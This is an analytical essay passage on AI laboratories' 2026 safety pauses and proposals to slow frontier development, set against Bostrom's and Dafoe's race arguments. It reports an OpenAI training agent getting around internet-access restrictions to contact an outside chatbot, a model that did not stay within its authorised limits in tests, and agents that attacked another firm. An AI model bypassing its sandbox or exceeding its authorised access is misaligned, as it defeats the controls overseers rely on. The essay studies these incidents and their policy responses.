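OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within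 its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can stop while others continue. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while preparing to go public. The decisions are weaker evidence against Anthropic's version, because the August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, and a laboratory can lose a few weeks without losing its place. Both leading laboratories were also dealing with similar failures at the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

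Each company paused alone, in response to something its own models had done. No company made its pause conditional on a rival's or offered a rival time to catch up on safety, so the pauses were not collaboration in Bostrom's sense.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei proposed something closer to collaboration in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It had three steps: laboratories would embed evaluators from outside organisations, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

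Seven months earlier, Anthropic had thought unilateral commitments pointless when competitors were racing ahead. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can admit evaluators on its own and lose some secrecy and convenience but very little of its lead. A company that pauses gives up its lead, and Amodei placed pausing among the steps that require cooperation from others.

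OpenAI's pledge is the first clear case of a leading laboratory matching a rival's safety commitment. A trusted evaluator inside each laboratory could ease the mutual suspicion that worried Bostrom. Dafoe had expected an agreement to slow down to be difficult to verify. The pledge would make verification easier, though it does not slow any laboratory down by itself.

The second step had less support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He holds that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That is enough if the danger comes from a company's own mistakes, but it does not reduce the pressure from rivals. Altman and Pachocki had acknowledged that pressure in June,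 writing that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". By early October the White House accord had added outside auditors, but the companies had not announced any agreement on pace.

Altman does not mention Bostrom in his April principles, and neither he nor Pachocki does in the June plan. Anthropic's explanations in February concerned its competitors. Altman and Amodei had known the book's arguments for more than a decade (Altman recommended it in the 2015 post for which he thanked Amodei), so they may have absorbed its way of thinking about races without citing it. But a company losing ground to rivals can work out without Bostrom that pausing would put it further behind, and one whose agents have just attacked another firm has reason enough to stop them.
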